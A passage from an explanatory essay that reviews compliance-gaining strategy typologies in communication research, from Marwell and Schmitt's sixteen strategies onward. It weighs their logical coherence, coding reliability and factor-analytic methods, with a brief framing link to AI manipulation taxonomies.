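# Compliance-gaining strategy typologies and their lessons for AI manipulation lists

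## Compliance gaining, message strategies and what a typology should do

Compliance gaining is the attempt to get a particular person to do something they might not otherwise do. Examples include a mother trying to get her son to do his homework and a tenant asking a landlord to fix the boiler. The person who wants the thing done is the persuader, and the other person is the target. The research goes back to 1967, when the American sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published a list of sixteen strategies. Many other lists followed, and by the 1990s critics were arguing that they were incoherent and incomplete.

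People who build, test and regulate AI systems now keep similar lists of named techniques, which they use to label, measure or restrict persuasion and manipulation by AI. Do these lists have the faults that critics found in the older ones? If so, how much do those faults matter for the lists' intended uses?

Compliance gaining aims at behaviour, while persuasion, in the narrow sense, aims at a belief or an attitude. Either can happen without the other. An employee who thinks a new expense form is stupid may still fill it in because she won't be reimbursed otherwise, and a man whose dentist has convinced him that he should floss may still not do it.

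In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006) describes an experiment from his doctoral work that measured compliance and attitude change separately. Seventh-grade students received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pushed one group hard to side with the message, through the instructions and the offer of an attractive, guaranteed reward, and left another group much freer. The students under pressure conformed most in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed the most attitude change in the freer group. The essays were themselves statements of opinion, so this is a mild case of compliance.

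Not everyone draws the line here. Mahestu and Kustiawan (2016), in *What You Need to Know About*, reproduce a passage from a 2009 encyclopedia of communication theory that treats compliance gaining as the part of persuasion aimed at behaviour. Gass and Seiter, in *Compliance Gaining*, likewise speak of persuasion aimed at getting others to act. The difference is mostly one of labels, since on either account the goal is to get somebody to do something. Gass and Seiter also suggest that "compliance seeking" would be a better name. This point is more substantial, because a strategy is an attempt, and a list of strategies doesn't show whether the target complies.

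### Messages and strategies

Suppose a woman asks her neighbour for a 5 a.m. lift to the airport. She might say "Drive me and I'll cook you dinner on Sunday" or "There's a bottle of wine in it for you." Each is a message, meaning particular words used in a particular situation. The wording differs, but both messages offer a reward for the lift, so a researcher would classify them under the strategy *promise*. "Fine, then find someone else to feed your cat in August" would go under *threat*. A strategy is a category of messages that seek compliance in the same way, and most of the later problems come from deciding what counts as "the same way".

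Researchers wanted such categories because there are too many possible messages to study one by one. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, observed that a persuader in any given situation could choose among a virtually infinite number of messages, and concluded that a science of the particular message was all but impossible. A finding about a single message applies only to that message, but a finding about promises might hold for fathers, nurses and car dealers, provided that the messages in the category are alike in the respects that matter. This made typologies appealing. A typology is a list of strategies that its makers put forward as a classification of compliance-gaining messages.

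### The tests of a classification

Frické's *Logical division* takes the standard rules for classification from a 1918 logic handbook. Each step of a division should have a single basis, the property that separates the categories (nationality, say, or age). The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that nothing falls into more than one, and exhaustive, so that everything the scheme is meant to cover falls into some category.

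The handbook's example of a bad division sorts men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. It has two bases, nationality and occupation, so a French artist belongs in two categories. Frické adds that such a scheme might work by luck until a French artist turned up. With a single basis, the classifier knows in advance that the categories cannot overlap. Professionals make this mistake too. Frické cites a library scheme for education that divided learners into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives.

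A list of message strategies can easily mix different bases of classification. A list containing *promise*, *threat* and *humour* classifies the first two by what the persuader holds out and the third by tone of voice, so a joking promise fits twice. Boster found an overlap among the sixteen strategies of 1967. For example, a father tells his son that his friends would be proud of him if he did well in maths. This could be *positive esteem*, where people the target values will think better of him, or *positive expertise*, where compliance naturally brings rewards. Boster regarded such problems as "at least minor", but they are more serious for anyone counting strategies, because the number of esteem appeals a study finds will depend partly on the habits of whoever sorted the messages.

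Marwell and Schmitt (1967), in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, called their list preliminary but wanted it to encompass the wide range of compliance-gaining behaviours. A list can fall short of this by having categories that no message fits or by leaving some messages without a category. Boster reported that researchers in three follow-up studies had applied the sixteen strategies to eleven new situations and had always managed to write a suitable message for each strategy. This is decent evidence that none of the categories is empty, but no evidence that the list is complete. To test that, a researcher would have to start with messages that people produce on their own and see whether any fit none of the categories.

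Exhaustiveness is worth little by itself, because an "other" category makes any list exhaustive. Sperberg-McQueen, in *Classification and its Structures*, quotes Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Chinese encyclopedia, which divides animals into embalmed ones, suckling pigs, stray dogs, those that have just broken a flower vase, and so on. One of its categories is "others", so every animal has a place in the scheme, but the scheme is useless. Sperberg-McQueen also gives a formal proof that no single scheme can capture all the distinctions one could draw among a set of objects, so people have to choose between schemes on practical grounds. Even a typology that places every message in a category cannot record everything that makes one message different from another.

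The property that separates the categories should also be "definite and ascertainable", in Sperberg-McQueen's phrase, and coders should be able to ascertain it under the conditions in which they will work. If a strategy is defined as "being friendly in order to get one's way", a coder with a transcript can see the friendliness but has to guess at the purpose. A category's name rarely settles such cases. Sperberg-McQueen recommends written notes on what falls inside each class, and mentions that many large libraries add to their notes whenever they receive a book that is hard to classify.

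Hjørland, in *Classification*, points out that only some theories of classification demand a single criterion, exclusive classes and exhaustive coverage. The standard in social science has been stricter. The encyclopedia article *Typologies* requires that each case fit exactly one type, that the classifier state the dimension that the types divide, and that this dimension be central to the purpose of the research. Its example of a worthless typology divides men's attitudes toward women into blonde, faithful, intellectual and plump. How strict a typology needs to be probably depends on its purpose. The tactics in a handbook for sales staff can overlap freely, since nobody adds up the entries, but researchers who want to say that people threaten strangers more often than friends need categories that separate threats from everything else.

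### Measuring agreement between coders

The usual check on whether definitions are clear enough is to have two people sort the same messages separately and see how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because some agreement comes free. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* makes the point with coins: two observers who toss a fair coin for every case, with two categories to choose from, will agree about half the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

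κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

Say that two coders sort a hundred messages into promises and threats, with this result:

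| | Coder B: promise | Coder B: threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: promise | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Coder A: threat | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 promises and 30 threats, so Po is 0.70. Coder A labels 60 percent of all the messages "promise" and coder B labels 50 percent that way, so by chance both would choose "promise" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the messages. For "threat" the figure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Pe is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The coders achieved 40 percent of the possible improvement over chance, which is much less impressive than 70 percent agreement sounds.

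The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider. If each coder calls 90 of the hundred messages promises, and they agree on 82 promises and 2 threats, raw agreement rises to 84 percent. But chance would give 82 percent, so kappa falls to about 0.11. The gap narrows when a list has many categories that both coders use equally often. With sixteen such categories, chance agreement is only one in sixteen, and 70 percent raw agreement would mean a kappa of 0.68.

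*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* specifies that kappa is a measure for mutually exclusive categories, so it can't be applied straightforwardly to message typologies in which a message may properly carry two labels. High agreement also doesn't show that a classification is good. Two coders with a firm rule for the French artist ("always go by nationality") will agree about him every time, but the rule won't make the scheme any less muddled.

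### Power, influence and the earlier schemes

Several shorter schemes were in print by 1967. The best known came from the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who in 1959 named five bases of one person's power over another. Reward power comes from controlling something the target wants, and coercive power comes from being able to punish. Expert power comes from knowledge, as when a patient does what the doctor recommends. Legitimate power comes from a role or rank that carries a right to ask. Referent power comes from the target's wish to be like the person asking. One person can hold all five, as a head surgeon may well do over a trainee.

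Kelman distinguishes three processes by the target's reasons for accepting influence. In *compliance*, the target goes along to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. This is narrower than the "compliance" in compliance gaining, which covers doing the thing for any reason. In *identification*, the target goes along to maintain a relationship that is part of their self-image. In *internalization*, the target goes along because the behaviour fits values they already hold. Kelman ties each process to a different source of the influencer's power. Compliance is tied to control over what the target needs, identification to attractiveness, and internalization to credibility.

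The processes also differ in when the new behaviour appears, which Kelman tested in a study published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as high in control over resources, attractiveness or credibility, or as low in all three. The students filled in three questionnaires under different conditions. When the speaker had control over resources, the change in opinion depended on whether he could observe the answers. When he was attractive, it depended on whether the students had him in mind. When he was credible, it depended on neither.

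Boster matches Kelman's control over resources to French and Raven's reward and coercive power together, attractiveness to referent power, and the expertise side of credibility to expert power, while legitimate power has no counterpart in Kelman. The fit is fairly close, but neither scheme is, strictly speaking, a classification of messages. French and Raven classify the resources behind a request, and Kelman classifies the target's reasons for complying. The same words, "You need to stop drinking", may work through expert power on a patient who trusts the doctor's judgement and through referent power on one who admires her. Turning such a scheme into a list of messages therefore requires a new basis of division, one that a coder can see in the words. Whether a strategy such as promise belongs under reward power is, as Boster says, a question of logic and meaning, and a survey of who uses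 promises can't settle it.

### Deductive and inductive lists

Researchers can build a list of strategies deductively, from theory, or inductively, from what people say they do. A researcher working deductively might take the five bases of power, work out what a message drawing on each would sound like, and name strategies to match. One working inductively might ask people how they would get a flatmate to clean the kitchen, then group similar answers. A deductive list may include strategies that nobody uses and miss any that the theory overlooks. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argues that the inductive approach is more valid and more reliable. An inductive list still rests on theoretical assumptions, though. Sperberg-McQueen warns that schemes built up from data only look more neutral, because their assumptions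 are harder to inspect. In compliance-gaining research, someone still has to choose which situations to ask about and decide when two answers are similar enough to group together.

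## The sixteen strategies of Marwell and Schmitt

Marwell and Schmitt published two papers on compliance gaining in 1967. The first, *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* in *Sociological Quarterly*, sets out a general theoretical model of how people seek compliance, with particular emphasis on why different people use different techniques. The list of strategies is one part of this model. To show that the model was useful, Marwell and Schmitt applied it to the relationship between social class and which schoolchildren come to count as "behavior problems". The second paper, *Dimensions of Compliance-Gaining Behavior* in *Sociometry*, presents a questionnaire study based on the list.

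Marwell and Schmitt derived their list deductively from existing accounts of influence, and they called the result a synthesis in the subtitle of their theoretical paper. The existing accounts included the schemes of Kelman and of French and Raven, and Boster names similar ones by Talcott Parsons, Amitai Etzioni and Leon Festinger. He considers the 1967 list the most detailed. Some of its strategies seem to put older categories into words, as *promise* and *threat* do for reward power and coercive power. Others, such as the appeals to how the target will feel about himself, have no obvious counterpart among French and Raven's five bases. Boster observes that Marwell and Schmitt gave no detailed logical analysis of the categories, so a reader has to work out from the definitions how the sixteen fit together.

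The illustrations in the table concern a father who wants his teenage son, Dick, to study more.

| Strategy | Definition | What the father does |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | If you comply, I will reward you. | Offers Dick a bigger allowance in return for more work |
| Threat | If you do not comply, I will punish you. | Threatens to forbid Dick the car if he doesn't start studying |
| Positive expertise | If you comply, "the nature of things" will reward you. | Says that good grades will get Dick into college and a good job |
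| Negative expertise | If you do not comply, "the nature of things" will punish you. | Says that without good grades Dick will get neither |
| Liking | The persuader is friendly and helpful, to put the target in a good frame of mind. | Is as pleasant as possible before he mentions studying |
| Pre-giving | The persuader rewards the target before making the request. | Raises Dick's allowance, then says he now expects him to study |
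| Aversive stimulation | The persuader punishes the target continuously and stops only on compliance. | Keeps Dick from using the car until he studies more |
| Debt | You owe me compliance because of past favours. | Points out what he has sacrificed to pay for Dick's education |
| Moral appeal | You are immoral if you do not comply. | Says it is wrong for anyone not to get the best grades they can |
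| Positive self-feeling | You will feel better about yourself if you comply. | Says that Dick will be proud of himself if he studies |
| Negative self-feeling | You will feel worse about yourself if you do not comply. | Says that Dick will be ashamed of himself if his grades are bad |
| Positive altercasting | A person with good qualities would comply. | Says that Dick, being mature and intelligent, will naturally want to study |
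| Negative altercasting | Only a person with bad qualities would not comply. | Says that only someone very childish doesn't study |
| Altruism | I need your compliance very badly, so do it for me. | Asks Dick to study as a personal favour to him |
| Positive esteem | People you value will think better of you if you comply. | Says that the whole family will be proud of Dick |
| Negative esteem | People you value will think worse of you if you do not comply. | Says that the whole family will be disappointed in him |

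Definitions this short are easily distorted when copied. Boster's reprint omits the "not" from the definition of *threat*, so the persuader punishes the target for complying. KFUPM's *Marwell & Schmitt's 16 Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, a teaching handout from a Saudi university, reduces *positive expertise* to a claim about better chances in the future. "Put a coat on and you'll be warm" fits the 1967 definition well enough, but a coder working from the handout might well reject it.

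Ten of the sixteen strategies form five pairs, each with a positive and a negative version. In four of the pairs, the target can expect something good or bad to follow, and the pairs differ in where it comes from: the persuader (promise and threat), the nature of things (expertise), the target's feelings about himself (self-feeling) or other people's opinions (esteem). The fifth pair, altercasting, which means casting the other person in a role, is a little different, because the father is telling Dick what studying would reveal about him. Even so, the ten strategies come close to forming a grid, since they can be classified by what the persuader appeals to and whether the appeal is positive or negative.

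The other six strategies don't fit the grid. *Altruism* rests on what the persuader needs and *debt* on what he did in the past. *Moral appeal* exists only in a negative version, although a positive one, "It would be the decent thing to do," is just as easy to say. The definitions of *liking*, *pre-giving* and *aversive stimulation* describe things the persuader does, some of which he could do without speaking. *Aversive stimulation*, such as keeping the car from Dick until he studies, could take weeks. It isn't the exact opposite of *pre-giving*, since Dick gets the bigger allowance whether or not he studies but gets the car back only if he does.

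The mixture makes the list harder to check for completeness. A researcher could spot a gap in the grid, such as a positive version with no negative partner, but the six unpaired strategies share no principle that would show whether there should be a seventh.

### The questionnaire

Marwell and Schmitt wanted the questionnaire to show that their strategies applied generally. It described four hypothetical situations, including the one about the father and his son's homework. Boster later classified the situations by whether the two people are close and whether they will stay in contact for long, and found that the four happened to cover every combination.

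Marwell and Schmitt wrote one message per strategy for each situation, 64 in all. In the *positive expertise* message for the homework situation, the father tells his son that if he studies hard now he'll do well in college and get an exciting job. The 608 undergraduates rated every message on a six-point scale from "definitely would use" to "definitely would not use". This is the selection method, in which people rate how likely they would be to use messages that someone else wrote.

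Marwell and Schmitt then added up each student's four ratings for each strategy. A student who rated the four promises 3, 4, 4 and 5 would get a promise score of 16. This reduced each student's 64 ratings to 16 scores, but it hid any differences between situations. Ratings of 2, 2, 6 and 6 also add up to 16, even though that student would readily make promises in two of the situations and never in the other two.

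Marwell gave the data to Boster, who published the average rating for each strategy. A rating of 1 means that the student definitely would use the message and 6 that the student definitely would not, so lower numbers mean greater willingness. These are the averages for the five pairs:

| Pair | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 2.40 | 3.35 |
| Altercasting | 3.38 | 4.98 |
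| Self-feeling | 3.80 | 4.68 |
| Esteem | 3.99 | 4.95 |
| Promise and threat | 4.10 | 5.14 |

The students preferred the positive version in every pair, usually by about one point. Among the unpaired strategies, they preferred *liking* (2.91), followed by *pre-giving* (4.01), *altruism* (4.48), *moral appeal* (4.61), *debt* (4.77) and *aversive stimulation* (5.08). On average, the students leaned towards using only the four strategies that scored below the scale's midpoint of 3.5: the two expertise strategies, *liking* and *positive altercasting*.

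The students didn't always prefer a positive message to a negative one of another kind. They were more willing to use *negative expertise* than *promise*, perhaps because a father who warns Dick about college predicts a bad outcome but doesn't inflict it. The exact order may not mean much, though, because each average rests on only four messages. If Marwell and Schmitt had written milder threats, *threat* might not have come last.

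### Factor analysis and the five factors

Marwell and Schmitt then correlated the sixteen scores with one another. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two scores go together. If the students who were most willing to use *debt* were also the most willing to use *moral appeal*, the correlation between those two strategies would be high. Sixteen strategies make 120 pairs, too many to take in by eye. Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying variables, called factors, could account for most of the correlations.

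School marks are an easy example. Suppose that pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and that pupils who do well in French tend to do well in German, but that marks in mathematics reveal little about marks in languages. Two factors would explain this pattern, and most people would call them mathematical and linguistic ability. Each subject has a *loading* on each factor, a number for how strongly the marks depend on it. When the factors are uncorrelated, the loadings imply a correlation between any two subjects:

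r = (a₁ × a₂) + (b₁ × b₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two subjects' loadings on the first factor, and b₁ and b₂ are their loadings on the second. If algebra has loadings of 0.8 and 0.1 and geometry has loadings of 0.7 and 0.2, the correlation between them should be 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. If French has loadings of 0.1 and 0.8, its correlation with algebra should be only 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. In factor analysis, the researcher starts with the correlations and looks for a small set of factors whose loadings reproduce them as closely as possible.

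The researcher has to judge how many factors to keep, then name each one by guessing what the items with high loadings share. Somebody else might look at the same loadings and call a factor "likes the language teacher" instead of "linguistic ability".

Marwell and Schmitt settled on five factors:

- rewarding activity
- punishing activity
- expertise
- activation of impersonal commitments
- activation of personal commitments

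The first two names refer to rewards and punishments from the persuader, and the third to claims about how things will turn out. The last two differ in roughly the way that "It's wrong to waste your abilities" differs from "After everything I've done for you".

Marwell and Schmitt used an oblique solution, which allows the factors to correlate. This makes sense because a student who is comfortable with one sort of pressure may well be comfortable with another. When factors correlate, a researcher can run a second factor analysis on the factors themselves. Their second-order analysis produced two broader factors, one for the positive messages and one for the negative.

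Marwell and Schmitt treated the five factors as higher-level categories into which the sixteen strategies fall. Boster calls this a basic misinterpretation, and he seems to be right. The correlations come from differences between students, so two strategies will load on the same factor whenever the students who accept one tend to accept the other, whether or not the messages are alike. In a survey of what people drink, coffee and wine might load together because adults drink both and children drink neither, not because the drinks are similar.

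According to Boster, Marwell and Schmitt also argued that there were no significant individual differences in compliance-gaining behaviour. They attributed the small differences they found to "halo" or "use of scale" problems, but defined neither term. This is hard to reconcile with their five factors, because if the students didn't differ, the factors would have nothing to describe. It is also a strange position for two sociologists whose other paper that year strongly emphasised individual differences. When Boster reanalysed the ratings ten years later, he argued that a single dimension underlay all five factors.

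### The comparison with French and Raven

Marwell and Schmitt compared their five factors with French and Raven's five bases of power. Reward, punishment and expertise clearly correspond to reward, coercive and expert power. That leaves the two kinds of commitment to match with legitimate and referent power. Marwell and Schmitt hedged the comparison heavily and, according to Boster, found the match very forced.

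French and Raven's original definitions, in their chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959), show why. Expert power depends on the target believing that the persuader has special knowledge, but the expertise strategies don't require that belief. Dick's father can tell him that good grades lead to good jobs, and the message may work even if Dick knows as much about the job market as his father does.

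The commitments are harder to match. French and Raven define legitimate power as coming from the target's own values, under which he has an obligation to comply. It doesn't always involve rank or office. One of their examples is a person who complies because he earlier promised to help and doesn't want to break his word. That is clearly a personal commitment, yet it belongs under legitimate power. Referent power is a poor match too, since Dick can owe his father a great deal without wanting to be like him.

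Even reward power can overlap with referent power. French and Raven expected actual rewards, unlike promises, to make the target like the persuader more over time, which would build referent power. A father who is generous first and asks later may therefore be drawing on both. French and Raven thought that a real case of power rarely had only one source, and they presented their five bases as especially common and important ones among many. So there was little reason to expect five factors from a questionnaire to match those bases one for one.

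The positive and negative second-order factors fit the older scheme somewhat better. French and Raven acknowledged that reward and coercion can be hard to tell apart, since withholding a reward may feel like a punishment. They kept the two separate because they expected rewards to draw the target towards the persuader and threats to drive the target away. Students who expected the same would have had a reason to treat positive and negative messages differently. But the questionnaire had no targets, so it couldn't test French and Raven's prediction about how targets react.

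### What the 1967 study did not measure

The students in the study said what they would do in imagined situations, and an undergraduate who has never had children can only guess how he would talk to a teenage son. A student who rates every threat "definitely would not use" may be describing how he behaves or how he would like to behave. Because no student actually tried to get anyone to comply, the low ratings for *threat* don't show whether threats work.

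The format also limited what the study could find. The students couldn't write their own messages, so no strategy missing from the list could appear in the results. They rated each message separately, whereas a real father might try friendliness, then a promise, then taking away the car keys. And because they never sorted the messages into strategies, their ratings can't show whether other people would have classified the 64 messages as Marwell and Schmitt did.

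*Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* (1988) describes two studies that tested whether such ratings match what people actually say. The studies analysed the ratings item by item, in groups that usually come from factor analysis, and as a single total. Only one of these three methods gave results that corresponded to people's actual messages.

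## How later researchers built their own lists

The students who filled in the 1967 questionnaire could only react to messages that Marwell and Schmitt had written. Most of the researchers who drew up new lists over the next two decades instead asked people what they did or said to get their way, then developed categories to fit the answers. They had to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, and how to reduce hundreds of answers to a usable set of categories. Different choices produced anything from four categories to 22.

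### Essays on getting one's way

For *Multidimensional Scaling of Power Strategies*, the psychologist Toni Falbo (1977) asked 141 people to write an essay called "How I Get My Way" and sorted what they described into sixteen strategies. Marwell and Schmitt also listed sixteen, but this is a coincidence, as the two lists have little in common apart from *threat*. Falbo's strategies include *simple statement* (saying what one wants without offering evidence or making threats), *hinting*, *reason*, *persistence*, *compromise*, *deceit* and *thought manipulation* (making the target believe the idea was their own). Most of these everyday strategies are missing from the 1967 list.

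The essay's title also led participants to describe behaviour that isn't compliance gaining. *Evasion* means doing what one wants while avoiding the person who would object, and *fait accompli* means openly going ahead regardless. A teenager who slips out to a party has got his way, but his parents haven't complied. If Falbo had asked how people get others to agree to things, these two strategies would probably not have come up.

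Falbo then used multidimensional scaling to map how the sixteen strategies related to one another. In this technique, judges rate how alike the strategies in each pair are. A computer then plots the strategies as points, placing two strategies closer together the more alike the judges rated them.

Suppose the judges put the difference between *hinting* and *reason* at 3, between *reason* and *threat* at 4, and between *hinting* and *threat* at 5. These three strategies can't all go on a straight line, because the longest distance would then have to equal the other two added together, which is 7. On a flat sheet they fit exactly, as the corners of a right-angled triangle. The judgements therefore need two dimensions. With sixteen strategies there are 120 distances to satisfy at once and the fit is never perfect, so researchers measure the misfit with a statistic called stress:

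stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, d̂ is the distance implied by the judgements, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means a perfect fit. Extra dimensions reduce the stress but make the map harder to read, so researchers normally stop adding them when one more brings little improvement.

The computer works out how far apart the points on the map should be, but a person has to decide what the directions mean. Falbo settled on two dimensions. One runs from rational strategies, such as *reason*, to nonrational ones, such as *evasion*. The other runs from direct strategies, such as *simple statement*, to indirect ones, such as *hinting*.

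Scaling of this kind avoids the mistake that Boster found in Marwell and Schmitt's factor analysis. Their factors grouped strategies that the same students were willing to use, whereas Falbo's judges compared the strategies themselves. But the judges could compare only the strategies Falbo gave them, so the resulting map can't reveal a missing one. It also can't show whether two coders reading a transcript would agree on which remarks were hints and which were thought manipulation.

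### Letting people sort their own messages

In 1980 Cody, McLaughlin and Jordan published *A multidimensional scaling of three sets of compliance‐gaining strategies*. Participants wrote down the strategies they would use in three situations and also sorted them into piles. Sorting gives a measure of similarity without a rating scale. If 24 of 30 people put two messages in the same pile, the messages have a similarity of 0.8.

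Cody and colleagues used scaling to map the messages and cluster analysis to group them. The most common form of cluster analysis starts with each message in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one remains. The researcher chooses which step's groups to keep, so the number of categories is partly a matter of taste.

The groups they found were *direct-rational*, *manipulation*, *exchange* and *threat*. A fifth group, claims of expertise, appeared only in the situation that involved negotiating. If they had chosen three other situations without a negotiation, the list might well have had four categories, and nobody would have noticed a gap. It is hard to know how many more categories would have appeared with more situations.

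Some of the groups matched strategies that two other research teams had used in 1979, so the groups weren't purely a product of this study's method. Cody and colleagues concluded that researchers studying what affects people's choice of strategy should offer participants more relevant strategies.

### Influence at work

The best-known workplace list comes from Kipnis, Schmidt and Wilkinson (1980), in *Intraorganizational Influence Tactics*. They asked 165 people with jobs to describe an occasion when they had got a boss, a co-worker or a subordinate to do something. The accounts contained 370 tactics, which the researchers first sorted into fourteen categories. They then turned the tactics into a questionnaire of 58 items and asked another 754 working people how often they used each one. A factor analysis of the answers produced eight dimensions:

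- assertiveness
- ingratiation
- rationality
- sanctions
- exchange
- upward appeals, or getting support from higher up
- blocking, such as working slowly until the other person gives in
- coalitions

The raw material is better in one respect than anything in the 1967 study, because these people were describing things they had actually done, though they may have remembered them in a flattering way. The second stage is more doubtful. Factor analysis groups tactics that the same people use, so Boster's objection applies again. *Assertiveness*, for instance, includes both reminding someone repeatedly and losing one's temper with them. Perhaps pushy people do both, but they are very different messages.

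The reduction from fourteen categories to eight dimensions also removed the categories for direct requests and clandestine tactics. Someone who knows only the eight could easily conclude that people at work never make direct requests.

Two of the eight, upward appeals and coalitions, involve third parties. An employee who wants figures from a colleague may stop asking and go to a manager instead. The 1967 strategies don't include this. Even in the esteem strategies, the persuader only mentions other people's opinions and doesn't ask those people for help. Such tactics are easy in an office because everyone knows who reports to whom.

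*How Managers Influence Subordinates* draws on structured interviews that produced 257 usable accounts of managers trying to influence people below them, and sorts the tactics into seventeen categories. The researchers included failures as well as successes, and asked why each attempt had turned out as it did. Kipnis and his colleagues covered influence up, down and sideways, but used fewer than half as many categories. The number of categories on a list evidently depends a good deal on how finely its makers chose to sort, so it is a poor guide to how many ways of influencing people there are.

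### Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's fourteen strategies

Richard Wiseman and William Schenck-Hamlin built their list as a rival to deductive lists. They collected open-ended answers about how people would handle persuasive situations, derived fourteen strategies from them and used multidimensional scaling to check the result. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* presented the list in 1981 as more valid and reliable than deductive ones.

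Ten of the fourteen strategies are fairly similar to ones on the 1967 list. *Promise*, *threat*, *debt*, *altruism* and *aversive stimulation* kept their names. *Ingratiation* covers much of what *liking* and *pre-giving* did. *Esteem* and *guilt* concern how the target will feel about himself, and *allurement* and *warning* concern good and bad consequences that don't come from the persuader. Altercasting and *moral appeal* are no longer separate strategies.

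The remaining four are new:

| Strategy | What the persuader does | A flatmate who wants the kitchen cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Simply asks | "Could you clean the kitchen tonight?" |
| Explanation | Gives reasons for complying | "The landlord's coming at nine, so it needs doing tonight." |
| Hinting | Describes the situation so that the target works out what to do | "Wow, we're out of clean plates again." |
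| Deceit | Misrepresents the request or its consequences | "The landlord's coming at nine." (He isn't.) |

Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin had a strong case that the older list left out important strategies. Asking is probably the first thing most people do when they want something, but the students in the 1967 study could not choose it.

The claim to greater validity is easier to support if a valid list is one that contains what people say they do, since this list was made from such statements. But it may do no better at keeping its categories apart. *Deceit* depends on whether the message is true, which has no bearing on whether it is a promise or an explanation, so the flatmate's invented landlord belongs in two categories. A coder with only a transcript might also not know that the landlord wasn't coming. The scaling doesn't settle whether coders can tell the categories apart, because people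 can agree that deceit and explanation are very different and still be unable to tell which one a given message is. Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin did try to identify the properties that distinguish the strategies, in a 1982 paper with a third colleague.

### What people try first

All of these lists treat strategies as alternatives. In 1977, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson suggested instead that people know a standard "persuade package", a set of methods to try in order. It began with asking, moved through appeals to the relationship, reasons and bargaining, and ended in threats and force.

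Rule, Bisanz and Kohn tested this in three studies, reported in *Anatomy of a Persuasion Schema* (1985). In the first, people reported whom they persuaded, who persuaded them, and what sorts of things people persuade friends, fathers, enemies and others to do. The goals formed a small set, though larger than the one Schank and Abelson had proposed. They were much the same for every kind of target, except that people don't normally seem to try to persuade their enemies.

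The strategies came from the second study, in which participants took nine of these goals and listed all the ways a person could achieve each one. As before, a standard set of methods emerged, including some that Schank and Abelson had missed. In the third study, participants ranked the methods in the order someone would use them. Asking came first, followed by self-oriented methods, methods that concern the two people together, appeals to principle, and finally negative tactics. Rule and colleagues had expected this order, which differed from Schank and Abelson's.

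This gave researchers some evidence about the order in which people try methods, which the 1967 questionnaire couldn't provide. It was evidence only of what people believe, since nobody watched anyone work through the list. If the belief is roughly right, it affects how researchers should interpret their counts. Someone who asks, hears "yes" and stops has used one method, so a study that records only first attempts will find many requests and few threats. A study of stubborn targets would find more of the later methods, even if the persuaders were equally nice.

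### Regrouping the tactics by power

Wheeless, Barraclough and Stewart (1983), in *Compliance-Gaining and Power in Persuasion*, regrouped the tactics on existing lists by the kind of power each one uses, without collecting a new set of answers. According to Levine (1992), in *The Effects of Power and Message Factors Upon Success in Gaining Compliance*, they started from the idea that power is the potential to influence someone's behaviour and compliance gaining is the use of that potential, so different tactics should arise from different sources of power.

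They distinguished three abilities a persuader may have: affecting what the target expects to happen, drawing on a relationship with the target, and invoking the target's values and obligations. Of the 1967 strategies, *promise* and *threat* would fall under the first, *liking* under the second and *moral appeal* under the third. The scheme is close to Kelman's three processes, in which people go along for the sake of rewards, relationships or values they already hold.

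A list with a single basis of division is better than one that mixes several. But coders still can't tell from the words alone which kind of power a speaker is using, a problem they also have with French and Raven's bases. A request like "Could you shut the window?" also has no clear place on the list, because it doesn't appeal to consequences, relationships or values.

Levine describes a 1989 experiment that offers some evidence on whether people's tactics match their power. Boster and colleagues varied how much each person depended on the other and recorded the messages people actually used. People with more power than their partners made more threats than people in equal pairs, as one would expect, but so did people with less power. If threats simply expressed coercive power, the weaker party should have had little to threaten with.

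Levine's own experiment had 108 people bargain over hypothetical used cars. He controlled power by changing each side's alternatives, since a buyer who can get a similar car elsewhere doesn't need this seller. The results fit better with a model in which the same message works better or worse depending on who has the power. They generally didn't fit another model he tested, in which power shapes the messages and the messages then produce success, although power did have some effect on what people said. The first pattern also varied with the bargainers' sex and personality.

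Neither experiment covers all three of Wheeless and colleagues' kinds of power, because having other buyers to turn to is different from having a moral claim on someone. Still, the experiments offer little support for inferring a persuader's power from their choice of tactic.

### Teachers and students

Some researchers gave up on a general list and made one for a single setting. The most developed example is a list of "behavior alteration techniques" that teachers use to manage students. It came from a series of studies on classroom power, in which researchers first asked teachers and students about French and Raven's five bases of power.

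In *Power in the Classroom III*, Kearney, Plax and colleagues (1985) asked students to list techniques and typical messages without giving them a scenario, then derived eighteen techniques from the lists. When schoolteachers were asked which ones they used, they reported frequent use of only seven, mostly involving rewards or the rest of the class as an audience. People can evidently recognise a technique as something teachers do even if teachers don't use it often.

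The researchers also had teachers produce techniques of their own, as Claus (2013), in *The Effects of Student Behavior Alteration Techniques on Student Motives to Communicate*, recounts. This tested whether the list was complete, and it wasn't. The teachers' answers led to four more techniques, making 22:

- *deferred reward* ("It will help you later on in life")
- *punishment from others* ("No one will like you")
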